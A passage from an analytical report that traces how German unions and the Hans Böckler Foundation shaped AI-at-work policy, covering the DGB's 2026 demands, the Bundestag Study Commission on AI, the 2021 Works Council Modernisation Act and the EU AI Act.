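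About 5% of the workplaces in IG Metall's survey appear to have used AI to select applicants. The DGB reported 18%, but that must be a share of only the workplaces that had AI. The DGB also reported that 64% used AI to write text, which would be impossible as a share of all workplaces, since only 27% used AI at all.

### The DGB's demands in 2026

By February 2026 the DGB had reduced its programme to three "pillars". The first is forward-looking co-determination, which starts before a company buys an AI system. Works councils could force the employer to sign a framework agreement on how to introduce AI, and they would keep their rights even if a third party ran the system. The last demand might help in cases like the Hamburg case over ChatGPT.

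The second pillar is a compulsory assessment of AI's effects in each workplace, covering jobs, health, training and data. The third is the Employee Data Protection Act, which would normally forbid monitoring of performance and behaviour, and would rule out AI forecasts of how employees will perform. The DGB kept its demand that unlawfully processed data not be used against employees. Certification and the Hippocratic oath are not among the pillars.

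The EU's AI Act lets member states set rules on AI at work that favour employees. The DGB wanted Germany to use that option straight away, in the law that implements the Act.

Most of the programme can be clearly traced through the DGB's own papers. In 2020 the DGB advised companies and works councils to aim for an agreement on the process of introducing AI. In a 2024 discussion paper quoted by Köster and Seifert, it called for co-determination over the whole process of planning, design and evaluation. By 2026 it wanted works councils to be able to compel such an agreement. The DGB could have moved from its 2020 position to its 2026 one simply because it saw employers decline to cooperate.

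The special issue shares some vocabulary with the Hans Böckler Foundation. A project described in the foundation's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* also promotes "vorausschauende Mitbestimmung" (forward-looking co-determination). But the DGB was already using "vorausschauend" for Good Work by design in 2020. The special issue does not include the project's more unusual proposals, such as a moderated dialogue over a system's specifications.

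The traffic-light system is a better candidate for the foundation's influence. The DGB now wants to sort AI systems by risk in this way, and the HIIG study, part-funded by the foundation, had described such schemes in 2023. The timing and the specific content are both consistent with influence. But the DGB attributed its models to practice and research in general, and listed the city of Stuttgart, IBM, Bosch, Telekom and the Federal Employment Agency as examples of successful introduction. HIIG's researchers had found traffic-light schemes in companies, and the DGB may have learned of them from the same companies or their works councils without reading the study.

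The special issue names many more research bodies than the 2020 paper, including the federal institute for occupational safety, the Kiel Institute, the Weizenbaum Institute, MIT and the OECD, but it cites no studies by the foundation. The closest it comes is a favourable review of *KI im Betrieb*, the handbook co-edited by Ernesto Klengel. The review presents Klengel's view that works councils can influence AI through existing rights, even though the law doesn't list AI among the matters for co-determination. The review doesn't mention that he runs the foundation's labour law institute.

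Klengel's other work shows how similar the positions of the foundation and the DGB are. Grasy, Seibold and Klengel (2024) wrote *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, a guide to co-determination over AI, for the foundation. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026) argued that works councils do their best but that standards beyond the single workplace are essential in the medium term. In 2020, the DGB already wanted unions and employers to help develop such standards for whole industries.

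The DGB argued that employees who fear for their jobs avoid AI tools or slow down their introduction. It cited an analysis by two AI researchers, Davenport and Srinivasan, who had surveyed 1,006 executives around the world. Surprisingly, it did not cite the foundation's study of German offices, in which Lühr and Kämpf had made much the same point in 2025. The DGB also opened the issue by remarking that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and workplaces were scarce.

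The editors may not have known about the foundation's study, or may have thought interviews were too weak as evidence. They may also have preferred sources that sceptics would trust. The DGB used the words "even the business-friendly ifo institute" to introduce the finding that, three years after automation, productivity was 30% higher in companies with works councils than in those without. That comparison alone doesn't prove that the works councils caused the difference, but it is more persuasive coming from ifo than from the DGB's own foundation.

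Oliver Suchy also used a source from outside the foundation, opening a statement to the Bundestag on the AI Act with a quotation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The special issue describes Suchy as head of the DGB's department for policy and Good Work. The foundation's list of December 2025 gives Thomas Fischer a similar title, so the two may divide the department's work.

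The district paper by Köster and Seifert doesn't cite a study by the Böckler Foundation either. It relies on a 2019 conference volume from IGBCE's own foundation, the Stiftung Arbeit und Umwelt, for the union's demands. Its conclusion quotes Thorben Albrecht, co-author of the Böckler Foundation's working paper no. 200, but the quote comes from an article he wrote with Julia Görlitz for an online magazine.

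### The congress resolution and the draft law

In May 2026 the DGB's congress turned part of this programme into a formal resolution, *Antrag B03*. It calls for a binding right to enforce agreements on the introduction of new technology such as AI, easier access to experts, and better co-determination over employee data. It also suggests regional networks where employees from small workplaces could discuss AI. The DGB's federal executive proposed the resolution, and delegates adopted it with amendments. The resolution gives no research source for its demands on AI.

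For the details, the resolution refers to a complete draft of a new Works Constitution Act, which the DGB and its member unions presented in 2022 and which the DGB still treats as the basis for reform. The resolution credits the draft to the DGB and its unions collectively and names no individual drafters. Given their expertise, lawyers from the foundation's labour law institute were plausibly involved, but the resolution provides no evidence of this. If they wrote any of the clauses on technology, they influenced union policy more directly than any of the foundation's studies appears to have done.

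Employers remain unconvinced about co-determination. In December 2026 the DGB and the employers' confederation BDA reached a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

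## The Bundestag's Study Commission, the federal AI strategy and the 2021 law

Union views reached the Study Commission on AI mainly because a union official was one of its members. The Bundestag set up the commission on 26 June 2018 to examine how AI affects society, the economy and the environment, and to recommend action to lawmakers. It had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, and it invited many more experts to individual meetings (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020, executive summary). The permanent experts helped to write the report, while invited guests relied on members to take up their points. Since the parties nominated the permanent experts, a union with allies in a party had a better chance of a seat than most research institutes.

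### How union views entered

The Social Democrats (SPD), then governing with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), nominated four experts to the Study Commission. One was Lothar Schröder of ver.di's federal executive, according to a press release from the party's parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor*, 2018). The others were a robotics researcher, a lawyer and a representative of a network for the digital society. Schröder left ver.di's executive in September 2019 but stayed on the Study Commission.

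Six project groups did the detailed work. Schröder joined two of them, one on business and one on work, education and research. René Röspel, an SPD member of parliament, chaired the second. In the SPD parliamentary group's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), Röspel described the SPD's task as making sure employees' interests didn't get trampled.

Röspel and Schröder could not do this alone, because the SPD, the Left party and the Greens together were two seats short of a majority in the group on work. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the group had 13 full members in June 2020: five from the CDU/CSU, three from the SPD, two from the far-right AfD, and one each from the liberal FDP, the Left and the Greens. Anything the group recommended on co-determination therefore needed support from outside these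 three left-of-centre parties, which makes it more significant than the same demand in another union paper. The need for that support probably also explains some of the vague wording.

The final report appeared on 28 October 2020 and ran to about 800 pages, with 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. Bitkom (2020), the digital industry's association, praised it as a reference work, but this does not imply support for stronger works councils.

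### What it recommended on work

Schröder and Röspel (2020) collected passages on work from the Study Commission's report in a reader for people in and around the unions. They left the wording unchanged, but chose passages partly because they supported existing union positions and partly according to Schröder's personal preferences. The collection is a good source for what the Study Commission wrote about work, but it probably makes the whole report look friendlier to unions than it is.

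The Study Commission argued that co-determination had developed around machines that stayed the same for years after installation, and so doesn't suit systems that keep learning. It wanted works councils to have an effective say when a company sets an AI system's goals and configures it, and again when the company runs, evaluates and develops it, whether or not the system uses personal data. The recommendation goes well beyond section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act and is very close to the "procedural" right in the DGB's 2020 concept paper.

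The Study Commission suggested a framework agreement between employer and works council to avoid long negotiations over every new tool. The agreement would settle questions common to all AI systems, such as who may see the results, so that agreements on individual systems could be short.

The Study Commission wanted works councils to have rights of co-determination and initiative on training, so that they wouldn't have to wait for the employer to propose something.

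It was more cautious on employee data. It noted that data protection commissioners and unions had been asking for a specific law since 1984, but it mostly recommended good examples, technical standards and practical guidance on automated profiling. The project group's summary, published by the Bundestag in September 2020, includes two firmer rules for personnel management. People must keep making the decisions about staff, and employers may not feed software data that the people concerned can't consciously control, which might include an applicant's tone of voice.

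Employers could also find support in the report. In its analysis of strengths and risks, the Study Commission wrote that co-determination builds trust in AI but could delay innovation.

Several passages use the DGB's distinctive phrase "Gute Arbeit by Design", which the DGB had published in January 2019 and Schröder was in a position to introduce. By the tests set out earlier, this makes union influence on the Study Commission at least likely. The Study Commission also proposed adapting the Data Ethics Commission's "criticality levels" to workplaces, as the DGB had seven months earlier. That overlap is weaker evidence because both named the Data Ethics Commission as their source.

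### Schröder's scorecard

In the reader, Schröder used traffic-light colours to mark how far the Study Commission had taken up 21 demands that ver.di had made on AI.

| Schröder's verdict | Number | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 15 | Among others: early involvement of employees, support for works councils, a compulsory check for dangers before AI goes into use, a ban on autonomous weapons |
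| Partly adopted | 4 | Fair distribution of work; stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators; a legal right to lifelong training; a data protection law for employees |
| Not adopted | 2 | State-funded part-time training leave; encouragement and protection for whistleblowers |

The score of 15 out of 21 is weaker evidence of success than it appears, because Schröder was assessing a report he had helped to write. Many of the demands were also so broad that they were almost certain to be met. For example, nobody on the Study Commission was likely to oppose the demand that AI comply with ethical, democratic and social standards.

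Another demand was that AI should create more jobs than it destroys, and Schröder marked it as adopted. The Study Commission described a vision of Germany in 2030 in which this had happened and many employees enjoyed extra days off as an "AI dividend", but no law can guarantee that outcome. Elsewhere in the report, the Commission conceded that there was little solid research on how AI affects employment.

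Ver.di did best when it asked for general principles. Of the six demands that fell short, five would have required public money or a specific new law: the right to training, training leave, social insurance contributions, the data protection law and whistleblower protection.

Schröder doesn't seem to have graded leniently throughout. The Study Commission listed whistleblowing about breaches of the law among the things employees can do, which a more generous grader might have counted as a partial success.

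### The foundation's part in the report

In its report, the Study Commission cited a survey of works councils by the foundation's WSI institute in a passage on why work has become more intense. The works councils mainly blamed understaffing, poor management, more orders and badly organised work, and saw digitalisation as a secondary cause.

This counts as documented influence, but the Study Commission used the survey to warn readers against blaming digital technology or AI for everything. If anything, the finding weakens the case for special rules on AI.

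Surveys that the unions produced without the foundation's help supported their demands more directly. In its passage on co-determination, the Study Commission cited ver.di's 2019 survey of employee representatives. Only 9% said they were fully involved in planning AI, and a further 23% said they were partly involved. At the introduction stage, the figures were 23% and 33%. 88% wanted more and stronger rights at the planning stage. The Study Commission also used the DGB's Good Work Index and IG Metall's figures on personnel planning, and it heard from a member of a German works council at Amazon.

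Another possible link is Florian Butollo, who was the Left party's deputy member in the groups on business and on work. In *Designing AI tools to benefit workers*, Butollo argued that AI can augment human work if workers' representatives have a voice in introducing it, which is close to what the foundation's researchers have found. This similarity is not a reason to count Butollo as the foundation's representative. Butollo worked at the Berlin Social Science Center and the Weizenbaum Institute, and the profile published with the article mentions no post at the foundation.

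Input Consulting, a non-profit company in Stuttgart that is separate from the foundation, was the research body closest to Schröder. It had long worked with Schröder, and it edited and published the reader. It has also analysed survey data for ver.di.

There is no known submission by the foundation to the Study Commission. One may still exist, and someone from the foundation may have spoken at a meeting. The Study Commission listed its invited guests in annexes to the full report, but neither the official summaries nor the reader includes those lists.

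### The federal AI strategy

The government adopted its AI strategy in November 2018, less than two months after the Study Commission first met and before either of the DGB's papers on AI came out. Those papers therefore can't have shaped the strategy, although DGB officials could have made the same points to ministries in person.

The government argued in its AI strategy that co-determination and the early involvement of works councils strengthen employees' trust in AI and their acceptance of it, and the Study Commission later quoted this passage. Unions could hardly object to the argument, but it supported co-determination without adding a new right. The government also promised an observatory to follow AI's effects on work, which the labour ministry opened in 2020. The Study Commission wanted works councils to be able to rely on its findings.

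The evidence that the foundation influenced the federal AI strategy is rather weak. Its Work of the Future commission reported early enough to do so, and could plausibly have done so through Benjamin Mikfeld of the labour ministry, who was a member. But the ministry had already held its own long debate on digital work, "Work 4.0", and its 2016 white paper on that debate gave officials most of what they needed on co-determination.

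The government updated the strategy in December 2020 and raised the planned funding from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025. The update came five weeks after the Study Commission's final report, although the project groups had published summaries as they finished. Some members of parliament had worried that ministries would move ahead without waiting. In a question that the federal government answered in April (Bundesregierung, 2020), they urged it to use the recommendations without delay.

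No submission by the foundation to either version of the strategy has been found. A later project suggests that the labour ministry (BMAS) had little need of the foundation as a go-between. *Arbeiten mit künstlicher Intelligenz* (BMAS 2022), a study for the ministry, lists among its partners Oliver Suchy of the DGB, Detlef Gerst of IG Metall and Constanze Kurz of the general works council at Bosch. The list also includes people from the Bertelsmann Foundation and Fraunhofer IAO, but no one from the Hans Böckler Foundation.

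### One demand, followed into law

The unions' demand for outside experts made more progress than most of what they asked for. A works council that has to judge recruitment software may need someone who can read the technical documents. Under section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act, a works council could already call in an expert at the employer's expense, but only if this was necessary and the employer agreed to the terms. An employer could reply that the company's own IT department would explain everything, and the works council then had to accept this or go to court.

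Ver.di asked for easier access to experts during the ministry's Work 4.0 debate, and the ministry considered the idea in its white paper, according to the ver.di slides published by Gelbe Hand. The demand therefore existed by 2016, before the foundation began its first projects on AI in personnel management and before Wedde's legal opinion appeared in 2020, so it cannot have come from that research. It more likely came from works councils' experience of arguing with employers about experts for years.

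The DGB's ten-point plan of March 2020 would have dropped the need for the employer's prior agreement to outside expertise. The Study Commission softened this in October. It wanted "easy access" to such expertise, paid for by the employer or the state, and suggested looking into more state-funded advice centres on technology, but did not mention the employer's consent.

The Bundestag passed the Works Council Modernisation Act (Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz) in May 2021, and it took effect that June. Under the new wording of section 80(3), if a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI to do its job, the law treats an expert as necessary, so the employer can no longer argue that the council doesn't need one. The two sides can also agree on a standing expert for AI.

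But the Act kept the older requirement that the works council and the employer agree on the details, so the DGB got about half of what it had asked for. In the recruitment example, the employer can't dispute the need for an expert but can still object to the choice of expert, the scope of the work or the fee. If they can't agree, the works council still has to go to court.

Other parts of the Act follow a similar pattern:

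| Issue | DGB, March 2020 | Study Commission, October 2020 | Act of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | No prior agreement from the employer | Easy access, with employer or public funding | Need presumed for AI; terms still require agreement |
| Planning of AI | Co-determination over planning, introduction and review | An effective say from the setting of goals onwards | Existing duty to inform and consult the works council now names AI |
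| Training | Co-determination | Co-determination and a right of initiative | A conciliation board can mediate but can't impose a result |
| Employee data | A separate law and co-determination | Standards and guidance | No separate law |

The Study Commission's recommendations were closer to the DGB's position than the 2021 Act was. The Act did adopt the Commission's modest procedural proposal to let works councils meet by video conference, making permanent what temporary rules had allowed during the pandemic.

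Ver.di complained that the Act made it easier to bring in experts only for AI. This limit is also hard to apply, because the Act doesn't define AI and HIIG found that employee representatives often can't tell whether standard software contains it. A works council might therefore need expert help to determine whether the provision covers the software in question.

Employers' associations also objected, mainly over cost and delay. They have a point about cost, since the employer pays for advice that the works council may use to oppose the employer's plans. The objection about delay is harder to judge, because an expert's report takes time, but a works council that doesn't understand a system may hold it up for longer. By July 2026 the law firm Covington was advising employers, in *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), to check early whether an AI project requires the works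 council's involvement, which should reduce delays.

The Study Commission's influence on the Act is also uncertain. Its report came out seven months before the vote and favoured the general idea of easier access to experts. However, the labour ministry, which drafted the Act, had been considering this since 2016, so it didn't need the report for the idea. The report may still have helped an SPD minister win over a reluctant coalition partner.

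### Evidence on the EU AI Act and its use in Germany

The EU's AI Act gave the DGB another chance to seek what the 2021 law had left out. The Act requires employers to inform affected employees and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This adds little for German works councils, which already have rights to information and consultation, so Germany's option to set stricter rules matters more to the DGB. The DGB's known evidence to the Bundestag on the Act is Suchy's statement, which opens by quoting an outside research organisation.

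Two submissions to North Rhine-Westphalia's study commission on AI show more clearly where the DGB gets its evidence. In *Stellungnahme DGB Bezirk NRW zur Anhörung von Sachverständigen Enquetekommission IV* (2025), on work and training, DGB NRW, the DGB's state branch, said it based its assessments on papers by the DGB's federal executive, the knowledge of its own departments and advice from member unions. It did not list the foundation among these sources.

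Four months later the same branch gave evidence on start-ups and smaller companies, in *Stellungnahme DGB Bezirk NRW* (2026). This time it named the Hans Böckler Foundation, citing studies by it and by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the SPD, for the claim that start-ups are often "works-council-free zones". It argued that start-ups therefore often introduce AI without proper safeguards under labour law.

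The DGB has more use for outside research on start-ups than on ordinary workplaces, which would explain the difference between the two submissions. On ordinary workplaces, it can ask its unions and thousands of works council members. Unions have few members in start-ups, and where there is no works council, there are no council members to ask. As with the WSI survey in 2020, the demand for stronger co-determination already existed, and the foundation supplied a fact about workplaces.
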